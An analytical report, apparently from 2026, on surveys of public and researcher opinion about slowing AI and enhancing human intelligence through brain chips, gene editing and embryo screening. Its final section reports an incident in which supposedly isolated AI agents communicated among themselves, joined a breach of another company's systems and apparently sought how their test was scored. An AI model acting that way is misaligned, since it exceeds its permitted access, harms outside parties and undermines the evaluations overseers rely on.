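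Most people also doubted that brain chips would improve judgement. If the chips became widespread, 24% expected people's judgement and decision-making to improve, 42% expected no difference and 31% expected a decline. Better judgement is largely why Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers.

Pew's main gene-editing question was about changing an embryo's DNA to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, and 49% would not want this for their own baby. When the purpose was to make a baby more attractive, 74% were opposed. Intelligence is arguably more useful than good looks but less urgent than avoiding disease, so support for editing a baby's intelligence would probably fall in between.

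| Pew Research Center, November 2021 | Brain chip for faster thinking | Gene editing to cut a baby's disease risk |
|---|---|---|
| Would not want it for themselves or their baby | 78% | 49% |
| It would cross a line and meddle with nature | 63% | 52% |
| It would be no different from other ways people have tried to better themselves | 35% | 46% |
| Most people (or most parents) would feel pressure to use it if it became widespread | 60% | 73% |
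| Favour a purely medical use | 77% (movement for paralysed people) | 71% (treating a person's existing condition) |

Large majorities support the medical uses, even though the technology is the same. Most people therefore object to using implants or gene editing on someone who is healthy, or on an embryo that cannot consent, rather than to the technology itself. About half (53%) said gene editing would be more acceptable if doctors used it only on adults, who can consent.

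Among highly religious people, 81% said widespread brain chips would be meddling with nature, compared with half of people with low religious commitment. Evidence that an implant was safe might not persuade people who object to it as meddling with nature.

### Wanting it for oneself and wanting it for society

For both brain chips and gene editing, more people may be willing to use enhancement than think it would be good for society. At most 22% would want a brain chip, but only 13% called it a good idea. Up to half would want gene editing for their baby, but at most a third thought it would be good for society.

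Social pressure could explain the difference. A parent might wish that nobody edited embryos but still do it so their own child doesn't fall behind. Almost three-quarters of adults, and 68% of those with a child under 18 at home, thought most parents would feel pressure to edit their baby's genes if the practice became widespread. A survey of what people would do can therefore overstate how many want the technology to exist.

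At least 22% of adults (78 − 56) would refuse a brain chip for themselves but did not call the technology a bad idea for society. They may be unsure, or think other people should decide for themselves.

The claim that people would rather raise human intelligence than deploy AI quickly is about the direction society should take, so approval of augmentation for society is a better test than personal willingness to use the technology. Benson-Tilsen's plan depends more on personal willingness, because he expects the technology to be funded by demand from parents.

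### Choosing between embryos

In a Harvard survey published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, about three-quarters of respondents approved of polygenic embryo screening for disease, and about a third approved of it for other traits.

Meyer and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) asked about a goal closer to intelligence, improving a child's college prospects. For that purpose, 38% of respondents said they would probably use embryo screening and 28% gene editing. These are minorities, but substantial ones for technologies few people have encountered.

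College prospects are an imperfect stand-in for intelligence. Selective colleges have a limited number of places, so a parent may want their child to have an advantage over other applicants without caring whether the population becomes more intelligent. If every parent used the same screening, the competition would be just as hard. Supporters of enhancement as a response to AI instead want a benefit that grows as more people share it.

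The newest study found much more willingness, at least when the aim was to avoid low intelligence. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* describes research that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They recruited 1,467 American adults through Prolific, with quotas to match the national population. They asked 735 of them whether they would test embryos for four attributes if they were having fertility treatment. The other 732 saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and had to choose one from each pair.

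| Attribute | Would test for it | Drop in an embryo's chance of selection if its risk was above average |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

Suppose half the embryos had an above-average chance of low IQ and half had an average chance. People picked one embryo from each pair, so they picked 50% of the embryos overall. A 32-point difference then means they picked about 66% of the embryos with an average chance of low IQ and 34% of those with an above-average chance. An above-average chance counted heavily against an embryo, but people often accepted it to avoid something else.

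The researchers mainly conclude that people distinguish between medical and non-medical traits when deciding whether to test, but largely stop doing so once they have the results. Awad calls this "deliberate ignorance", meaning people would rather not look even though the information would affect their choice. A smaller study of 623 adults in China found the same pattern, with slightly larger effects.

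This is good evidence that people care about a future child's intelligence, but weaker evidence that they want embryo screening for it, because the people who chose between embryos were given the information without having to ask for it. Someone who finds such tests repugnant may still prefer the embryo with the better result after seeing it. The share who would seek out the information is closer to the 65% who would test for low IQ.

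Even that 65% is hard to compare with earlier results. Earlier surveys asked about selecting for high IQ, which sounds like seeking an advantage, while Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ, which sounds like preventing a disability. They think this difference may largely explain why 61% were open to testing for non-medical traits, more than earlier work had suggested.

The difference matters for AI because Benson-Tilsen's plan needs many more exceptional scientists, and parents could screen out embryos with a raised chance of low IQ for decades without producing any such scientists. The study's scenarios also presented every prediction in the same clean format, but real predictions of cognitive ability are much weaker between siblings, including embryos from the same couple.

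The journal accepted the design and analysis plan before the researchers collected their data, so they could not choose their hypotheses to fit the results. They reported that two of their seven hypotheses failed. But every answer was hypothetical, and people who go through IVF also have to consider cost, the number of embryos they have and the chance of a successful pregnancy.

For embryo screening, Benson-Tilsen's guesses at public support seem too low for preventing disease (45%) and roughly right for raising intelligence (30%). However, his plan would need stronger methods, and people were less willing to use gene editing than screening for the same goal.

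### Has support for enhancement grown?

No good survey question tracks opinion on genetic enhancement or brain chips over time. Pew surveyed 4,726 adults about gene editing, brain chips and synthetic blood in 2016, and Digital Trends reported that they were more worried than excited. In 2021, more people were excited than concerned about each of six possible enhancements. The difference may come from the wording, because the 2021 questions didn't say how the enhancements would be achieved. When Pew named the brain chip, most people who took a position opposed it.

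The descriptions of brain chips and gene editing also changed slightly between the two surveys. Pew compares the surveys cautiously and concludes that public awareness of these technologies had not grown much in five years. In 2021, no more than one in ten adults had heard or read a lot about any of the enhancements in the survey.

Opinions on such unfamiliar subjects could change quickly, and the direction is hard to predict. People who had heard at least a little about robotic exoskeletons were more positive about them than people who had heard nothing. But among people who knew a lot about the algorithms that social media companies use to find false information, more called them bad for society (47%) than good (40%). Pew's enhancement survey is almost five years old, so it cannot show whether AI's rapid progress has made people more interested in raising human intelligence.

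One repeated survey question touches on enhancement, and support for it appears to have fallen. The *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found that in late 2021, 63% of American adults with an opinion supported a ban on developing AI-enhanced humans. By 2023 the figure was 71%. The margin of error on this 8-point rise is about 4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

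The surrounding questions may explain part of the rise. The 2021 survey was mostly about the moral treatment of sentient AI. The 71% comes from a 2023 supplement in which the Sentience Institute put more emphasis on risk and safety, and people who have just answered questions about human extinction may be more willing to support a ban.

Support for the other bans also rose, by about 7 points for robot-human hybrids and 12 for sentient AI. This suggests that people had become warier of advanced AI in general, or that the new setting made them more cautious about all of it. Either way, the results don't support the idea that worry about AI makes people want to enhance humans with technology. They may even suggest that it makes people more opposed to enhancements that involve AI.

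### How many people could want both slower AI and enhancement?

In the 2023 supplement, the same respondents answered questions about both slowing AI and human enhancement. Of these respondents, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 71% supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans.

Robohorizon's *What's the common thread between AI and robotics* (2025) puts support for the ban at about 58%, compared with the Sentience Institute's 71%. The lower figure is probably a share of all respondents, while the Sentience Institute leaves out people with no opinion. If so, about 18% had no opinion (1 − 58/71).

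The figures for the other bans fit this explanation. Robohorizon gives roughly 60% for banning robot-human hybrids and 53% for banning sentient AI, compared with 72% and 70% among people with an opinion. That would mean about 17% had no opinion on hybrids and 24% had none on sentient AI. The higher share for sentient AI is plausible because sentience is a harder idea. But Robohorizon does not explain how it calculated its percentages, so 71% is the more reliable figure.

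Let *s* be the share of people who want AI slowed and *e* the share who do not oppose enhancement. The share who hold both views, *b*, must lie within these limits:

max(0, *s* + *e* − 1) ≤ *b* ≤ min(*s*, *e*)

If 71% support the ban, 29% do not. With *s* = 0.71 and *e* = 0.29, *b* ranges from 0%, if everyone who rejected the ban also rejected slower AI, to 29%, if they all wanted AI slowed. In either case, most people who wanted slower AI also wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans, because 29 is less than half of 71.

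These limits are approximate because some people had no opinion. If 58% of all respondents supported the ban, about 24% would have disagreed with it and 18% would have had no opinion. Suppose 18% also had no opinion about regulation to slow AI, so that 58% of all respondents supported it. Then up to 42% could have wanted slower AI without supporting the ban, but at most 24% could have wanted slower AI and disagreed with the ban.

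The true overlap is probably well below the upper limit. If views on regulation and on the ban were unrelated, 71% of the people who rejected the ban would also want AI slowed, which gives 0.71 × 0.29, or about 21%. If people who want AI slowed are also more likely to support the ban, the overlap is smaller. Because both policies have 71% support, the formula is simple:

*b* = 0.71 × 0.29 × (1 − φ)

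Here φ is the correlation between supporting the regulation and supporting the ban. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would reduce the overlap to about 14%.

People who want slower AI are probably more likely to support a ban on AI-enhanced humans. The Sentience Institute combined support for three bans, including that one, into a measure of caution about AI. People who scored higher on it also tended to see a greater risk to humanity's survival. Such people presumably want slower AI more often than others do, although the institute did not report how answers to the regulation question related to support for the ban.

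A habit of agreeing with survey statements would also raise the correlation, because someone who agrees with almost anything would appear to want both a slowdown and a ban on enhanced humans. The supplement contains some evidence of this habit. It reports that 71% agreed that they supported regulation that slows AI, while 37% agreed that they opposed it. Those shares add up to 108%, so if the same people answered both questions, roughly 8% or more must have agreed with both statements.

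The Sentience Institute has put the supplement's data online, so a researcher could count the people who supported slower AI and rejected the ban. That count would give the actual overlap for 2023, though it would still depend on what people took "AI-enhanced humans" to mean.

The survey defined "robots/AIs" and gave examples including robots and virtual copies of human brains, but it did not define an AI-enhanced human. Other statements were about sentient machines and robot-human hybrids, so many respondents probably imagined someone who was partly a machine.

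Someone could therefore support the ban and still welcome genetic enhancement. Pew's results suggest that some people would, because gene editing to prevent disease drew less opposition than a brain chip for faster thinking. But the two differ in purpose as well as technology. Although the 71% is good evidence that people dislike merging humans with AI, it is poor evidence of what they think about choosing embryos for intelligence.

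For genetic technologies, the only option is to combine separate surveys, and the result depends on the purpose. This means assuming that 63% of adults think AI is advancing too quickly, as Pew found in February 2026, and that the figures on embryo screening still hold.

| Use of embryo screening | Support | Smallest possible overlap with "too quickly" | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
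| Screening for disease | About 75% | 38% | 63% |
| Improving a child's college prospects | 38% | 1% | 38% |

More than a third of adults would then both think AI is moving too fast and approve of screening embryos for disease. The share who think AI is moving too fast and approve of screening embryos for college prospects could be anywhere from almost none to more than a third. Slower AI combined with wider embryo screening could be popular as long as the screening is for health, but that doesn't mean raising intelligence is popular.

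### Nobody has offered people the choice

Even an exact count of the overlap would not show whether people see enhancement as an alternative to rapid AI. The AI safety argument depends on people preferring to wait for more intelligent humans rather than develop AI rapidly, and no published poll appears to have described that choice.

The 2023 supplement came closest with a question about mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. The question mentioned enhanced intelligence and a greater ability to improve the world among the possible benefits, and also gave arguments against uploading. 59% of respondents opposed the technology, but they were comparing uploaded humans with ordinary humans, and the question did not offer uploading as an alternative to AI.

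Asking people directly to choose between genetic enhancement and superintelligence could raise or lower support for enhancement. Some people who dislike enhancement might accept it if they thought the alternative was superintelligence. Others might reject both more firmly because they distrust both and the question offers no other choice. Existing surveys can't show which reaction would be more common, since they ask people to compare enhancement with leaving humans as they are.

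In Pew's 2021 survey, people judged techniques as if they were already available. A fair question about the plan would also mention that the children would need about two decades to grow up, and that the benefits people hope to get from advanced AI might have to wait. Support could fall considerably once people knew this.

### AI as an assistant

People are more comfortable with augmentation from a device they can take off. Pew's 2021 survey asked about AI-guided robotic exoskeletons that workers would wear to lift heavy objects. While 62% considered widespread use of them no different from other ways humans have tried to better themselves, only 35% said the same of brain chips. An exoskeleton is removable and leaves the body unchanged. People also want to be able to turn brain chips off, which suggests that they value this kind of control.

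Exoskeletons increase strength rather than intelligence, but the answers also show what worries people about AI assistance at work. Only 32% thought widespread use would improve working conditions, and 31% thought it would make them worse. Exoskeletons would be more acceptable to 59% if employers had to use them for workers' safety rather than higher productivity. People seem to care about who benefits from the assistance as well as whether it works.

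The best evidence on mental work is about particular tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. Workers leaned towards having AI automate 46% of the tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. They also rated how much human involvement each task should keep, on a scale from AI working alone to a person doing nearly everything. In 47 of the occupations, the most common preference was an equal partnership.

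That is close to the partnership Licklider proposed. The results also show that workers don't treat automation and assistance as opposites. Someone may want AI to handle all their scheduling and to write reports with them, and both could make them more effective.

But wanting a partnership with AI is not evidence of wanting slower AI. Some workers who want a capable partner might hope companies improve it quickly. Others might fear that an AI good enough to be an equal partner will soon be good enough to replace them, and prefer that it improve slowly. Shao and colleagues asked about the division of work, so their results cannot separate these groups.

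Most people want to stay in charge of AI. In the 2021 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues found that 80% of people with an opinion agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. Someone could agree with that and still want no AI assistance at all.

Support for combining slower AI with augmentation is broadest when augmentation means this kind of assistance. Pew found in 2025 that more than half of Americans were open to letting AI help with day-to-day tasks, and in 2026 that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. If both shares held at the same time, at least 13% of adults would have both views, and the true share is probably much higher. By comparison, the minimum overlap was 1% for using embryo screening to improve a child's college prospects and zero for AI-enhanced humans.

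But many of these people may want the help without believing it makes anyone more intelligent, since many Americans told Pew in 2025 that AI would weaken creative thinking.

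## What do AI researchers and other experts want?

AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. When a large survey last asked them, in December 2024, 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic and 34% said faster progress would. The public leans much more towards slowing down. In 2026, many employees and some leaders of AI companies called for a slower pace, but nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 question to see how many researchers agree. On enhancement, professional bodies in genetics have opposed offering polygenic embryo screening even for disease, a use most of the public accepts.

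### An even split over pace

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the fourth survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third, from October 2023. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 675 people in the third survey answered a question about which rate of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

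AI Impacts asked about pace again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives some of them alongside the earlier figures.

| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic with faster progress | 38% | 34% |
| Most optimistic with the current speed | 27% | 29% |
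| Most optimistic with somewhat slower progress | 30% | About 25% |
| Most optimistic with much slower progress | 5% | 9% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 70% | 72% |
| AI spreading false information is a substantial or extreme concern | 86% | 83% |
| Average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | 16% | 18% |
| Median estimate of that chance | 5% | 10% |

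The same share of respondents preferred slower progress, but more of them wanted it to be *much* slower. If the pace question went to the same fraction of respondents in both surveys, about 380 people answered it in 2024. The margin of error on the four-point rise in "much slower" would then be a little over 3 points, so the rise is probably real. "Faster" also fell by about four points, but the margin there would be about 6, so chance could explain the fall.

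Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the most common objection to a slowdown, that careful companies or countries would fall behind careless ones. A researcher could answer "somewhat slower" and still oppose a law that bound only American companies. Support for an actual slowdown policy might be lower than 34%, although researchers who were content with the pace might accept a slower one in return for better safety.

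A researcher who chose "current speed" in 2024 might now prefer slower progress only because AI has sped up, and the public's "too fast" answers might have changed for the same reason.

### Seeing a danger without wanting to slow down

Researchers who consider AI very dangerous do not always want slower progress. In the fourth survey, 51% put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, but only 34% preferred slower progress. If the groups who answered the two questions had similar views, at least 17% of researchers saw a chance of 10% or more and did not choose a slower pace.

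One likely reason is that many researchers are hopeful. In 2023, 68% thought a good outcome from machines that outperform people at every task was more likely than a bad one. Nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but someone who expects AI to cure diseases may accept a risk that horrifies other people. Researchers may also doubt that a slower pace would reduce the risk, and prefer to spend more on safety research, which 72% supported.

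Most of them also don't worry about extinction day to day. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could give any answer. Someone can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more often about deepfakes.

The median estimate of the chance of disaster doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the average rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their answers.

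Researchers also expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. When AI Impacts surveyed them in 2022, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2059. That date moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. But the share who preferred slower progress did not grow between 2023 and 2024, so expecting AI sooner doesn't seem to lead researchers directly to want a slowdown.

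### Who counts as an expert?

For its fourth survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, down from 15% in 2023. It kept 1,580 after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

Low response rates distort survey results most when people's opinions affect whether they answer. If researchers who wanted slower progress were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, the true share who wanted it would be about 20% rather than 34%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 51%.

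In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is some evidence against a large bias. But a survey team can only compare response rates by traits it can look up, which don't include nonrespondents' views on the pace of AI.

Sampling from these conferences and journals also probably underrepresents staff at AI companies, which have published less there in recent years. These staff know the most about the most advanced systems, but they also have the most to gain financially from rapid progress, so it is hard to guess whether including more of them would raise or lower support for slowing down.

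### The public is more cautious than researchers

In August 2023, 72% of American voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. Two months later, 35% of AI researchers preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. The questions differed, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a gap that wide. The clearest difference is that far more researchers than voters want AI to speed up.

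Experts are also more hopeful than the public about AI's effects. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Pew surveyed over 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 U.S. residents who had published work on AI.

A smaller study, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), compared 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public, most of them European. It found a similar gap between experts and the public, but its experts were much more pessimistic. Only 33% of the practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term effect on society, and 51% of the practitioners expected a negative effect.

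These figures are weak evidence about practitioners in general. Loakman and Lin found respondents through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people swap surveys, so a response rate can't be calculated. Their practitioners included academics and company staff who rated their own knowledge of AI at 3 or more out of 5. There were only 76 of them, so four people changing their answers would move a result by about 5 percentage points. The survey is more useful as a reminder that "AI expert" can mean quite different groups.

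The best comparison on policy concerns an unusual kind of AI, one that could feel and perceive the world from its own point of view. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 US adults in May 2024, asking both groups the same questions.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
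|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% agree, 59% disagree | 41% agree, 31% disagree |
| Governments should ban it | 66% disagree | 31% agree, 41% disagree |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% agree, 40% disagree | 66% agree |
| Governments should never regulate it | 78% disagree | 70% disagree |
| Developers should start adding safeguards now | 68% agree | 85% agree |
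| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% agree | 59% agree |

Each person saw only half of the statements, so about 290 researchers and 410 members of the public judged each one. The 24-point gap over whether developers should ever build such AI is still far larger than its margin of error of about 6 points. The public was also more willing than researchers to have governments discourage its development, but there was no majority for this in either group.

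Much of the disagreement over regulation is about timing. Most researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate this kind of AI, but they were evenly divided over whether to start now. Their median estimate of the chance that it already existed was 1%, so many may have seen no need to hurry.

In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 43% of the members of the public who took a side supported a government ban (31 ÷ 72). Support was higher in Pauketat and colleagues' 2024 survey, where majorities of people with an opinion supported banning sentient AI. The size of the gap between experts and the public therefore depends on which public survey one uses, but the public was more cautious than the experts when Dreksler and colleagues asked both groups the same questions.

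### Why do they differ?

In 2023, 55% of AI researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about AI's future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Misunderstandings may explain some concerns, but they can't explain all of them, since researchers themselves think there is a substantial chance of disaster.

The public expected less AI progress than experts did on 71% of the questions in a forecasting project called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, according to Portfolio. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median guess was 10%. The public's desire for a slowdown therefore does not seem to come from expecting faster progress than experts do. If people came to share the experts' forecasts, they might want a slowdown even more.

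A simpler explanation is that people who choose to work on AI tend to like it and benefit from it. On copyright, Loakman and Lin found that 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public thought companies should be free to train AI on public material without consent. They suggest that practitioners have more to gain, because free training data speeds up their research and can help their careers. The same reasoning applies to the pace of AI, since faster progress means more jobs and money for researchers, while other people mostly hear that AI may replace them.

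Researchers know more about AI than most people, and self-interest doesn't make them wrong about it. But how much risk to accept for faster medical progress is partly a question of values, and knowing how to train a model doesn't give anyone special authority on those.

### What a letter can show

Several groups have signed public calls for restraint. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

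Signing a public letter about the pace of AI can be riskier than choosing "much slower" on an anonymous survey, because an employee who signs may annoy a manager or a future employer. A signature is therefore better evidence that someone holds a view strongly. It can also show who holds the view, which matters if the signatories have worked on systems that outsiders haven't seen.

The signatures can't be converted into a share of the field, because nobody knows how many people saw the letter and decided against signing. The 1,100 signatures would be 11% of the companies' staff if they had 10,000 employees between them, and about 2% if they had 50,000. Even an exact staff count wouldn't show what share of employees agree with the letter, because those who did not sign may have disagreed, disliked one sentence, feared for their jobs or never received it. People who want faster AI can't be counted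 either, because there is no opposing letter for them to sign.

Comparing the three texts can't measure a trend either. The 2023 letter called for a temporary pause on large models, while the 2025 statement was only about superintelligence, so someone could sign one and reject the other. The number of signatures also depends on how hard the organisers work and how much news coverage the texts get.

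Interviews have the same limitation. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade itself calls the sample unrepresentative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are overrepresented.

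In the interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. About half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey also gave an estimate of 10% or more, though their question also covered permanent disempowerment. Nanda's estimate is therefore fairly ordinary, but it is rare for someone working at an AI company to give one like it on camera. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss. His estimate is much more unusual, since only 26% of surveyed researchers gave 25% or more.

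### Company heads who say they want a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed, and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, wrote that "Dario is right".

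They committed to less than they called for. Anthropic promised to carry out only the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outside evaluators may find dangers that lead a company to delay a model, but having evaluators doesn't by itself slow development. The steps that would directly slow AI depend on competitors and governments.

Irving thought this was too little. According to Smartmania, he told Reuters that the companies overestimate the extent to which they face a pure coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. A company head might reply that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. That reply is stronger if competitors are close behind and would not stop too. The companies are well placed to judge whether this is so, but they also have a reason to exaggerate it.

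There are other reasons to be cautious about what leaders say. An agreement to slow down together could protect the companies already ahead, and a reputation for responsibility may help with regulators. Musk signed the 2023 letter and launched his AI company, xAI, later that year. Still, when the head of a leading AI company publicly calls for slower progress, critics can hold him to it, and the idea is harder to dismiss as something only outsiders want.

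### Has expert opinion moved since 2024?

AI Impacts collected its latest answers almost two years before these statements, so those answers can't show whether researchers have moved in the same direction. A newer survey gives a hint. In October 2026 the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, and nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced AI slowed, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

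*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping such development. This is probably the same survey, in which case more than a tenth of respondents wanted to stop development altogether.

More than half is well above the 34% who preferred slower progress in 2024. A sample of 103 has a margin of error of almost 10 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Still, the two surveys do not establish a trend, because Cybernews asked about the most advanced AI and AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. Cybernews also accepted people who had written only preprints, which are papers not yet peer-reviewed. People with strong feelings about AI may have been especially willing to answer after a summer of alarming news.

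In the Cybernews survey, 49% of respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29% expected it to be bad. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. As in the earlier surveys, many researchers seem hopeful about the long run but afraid of what could happen in the next few years.

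Expert opinion has therefore probably moved somewhat towards slower AI. The strongest evidence is the rise in "much slower" answers by 2024, and the Cybernews result and the employees' letter are consistent with it. AI Impacts could check this by asking a new sample its old question.

### Experts on human enhancement

None of these results suggests that AI researchers want to raise human intelligence instead. The survey questions described here were about AI, and Amodei's three proposals are about controlling it. Experts who want slower AI mostly want time for safety research, outside checks or regulation, though a small group argues for combining a halt with enhancing human intelligence.

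Doctors and geneticists would have to provide enhancement, and their professional bodies have been wary of it. In a 2022 policy paper, the European Society of Human Genetics called the use of polygenic scores to choose embryos "an unproven, unethical practice". It objected that nobody had done clinical research on how well such tests work in embryos. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2023 that the tests were not yet appropriate for clinical use.

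The public is more relaxed, at least about screening for disease, as the 2024 Harvard survey found. The groups differ partly because they were answering different questions. A professional body has to decide whether clinics should sell a test today, given how well it works, while a survey respondent may imagine a test that works.

Like open letters, statements by professional bodies don't show how widely a view is shared, since a committee writes them and they don't reveal how many members agree. A survey that asked IVF doctors and geneticists the Harvard questions would measure the gap better.

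Doctors who say "not yet appropriate" could change their minds if the scores improve, but ethical objections may remain. Screening for intelligence faces both kinds of resistance, because the predictions are weak and fewer people approve of the purpose. Benson-Tilsen expects parents' demand to fund the technology he wants, but parents would still need clinics willing to offer it.

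## What changes people's minds about the pace of AI?

People who see more danger in AI, or who distrust the companies that make it, are more likely to want it slowed, but surveys show only a correlation. Experiments show that reading about an AI catastrophe makes people rate the danger somewhat higher, at least for a few minutes, but not that it makes them want slower AI. The most dramatic incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's systems broke into another company's computers, has had little visible effect on the polls.

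A correlation between two opinions is the weakest evidence that one causes the other, because the cause could run in either direction or something else could produce both. A before-and-after comparison is better, although other things usually happen in the meantime. In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who sees a message, so a large difference between the groups afterwards almost certainly comes from the message. But reading a few headlines in a survey isn't much like following the news for months.

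The October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos is a good guide to what people fear. The pollsters asked 2,545 adults about possible results of AI's growth, though they put some questions to only half of them.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share calling it a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
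| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Most people are more worried about hacking and jobs than about extinction. The finding that 62% fear AI will weaken human thinking is also relevant to intelligence augmentation.

These ratings don't show which fear makes people want slower AI. Majorities in every party and age group saw a high risk of hacking, so fear of hacking may help explain why caution is so common, but it can't explain much of the disagreement between people.

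### Fear of job losses

In the September CBS News poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects. Worry about jobs was also especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI rather than promote it. These are correlations, and people who already dislike AI may expect the worst of it on every question, including jobs.

Trends give slightly better evidence. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%, and the share who saw AI as harmful rose by eight points. Adults under 30 turned against AI most sharply. The share of them who saw it as harmful rose by 11 points, and the share who expected it to reduce jobs also rose, from 62% to 75%.

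Older workers fit this pattern less well. Gallup found that the share of people aged 45 to 59 who expected job losses also rose, by nine points. Yet in Pew's surveys, concern about AI among people aged 50 to 64 fell by five points over roughly the same year. The age groups and questions differ, but fear of job losses doesn't seem to make everyone more concerned about AI in general.

People's expectations about how AI will affect jobs don't depend much on the kind of work they do. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities, although chatbots mostly do office work. Many workers are probably relying on what they have heard rather than what is happening in their own workplace.

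Politics may also affect the answers. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed Americans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The share was 50% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans. Part of this gap could be because Democrats and Republicans do somewhat different jobs, and part because Democrats have a more negative view of AI.

Some campaigners think messages about jobs persuade people better than warnings about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Based on their message tests, they say concern rises more when messages are about employment, relationships or mental health. But their goal was to involve the public in AI governance, and a person can campaign for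 help for displaced workers without wanting slower AI.

### Did the July breach change opinion?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main aim was to find out how the test was scored. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks.

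The breach can't explain most of the recent growth in worry, because that growth came first. Quinnipiac found in March that people expected more harm from AI, and Gallup conducted its survey in May. Pew's latest measure of concern, from June, is also too early to show any effect.

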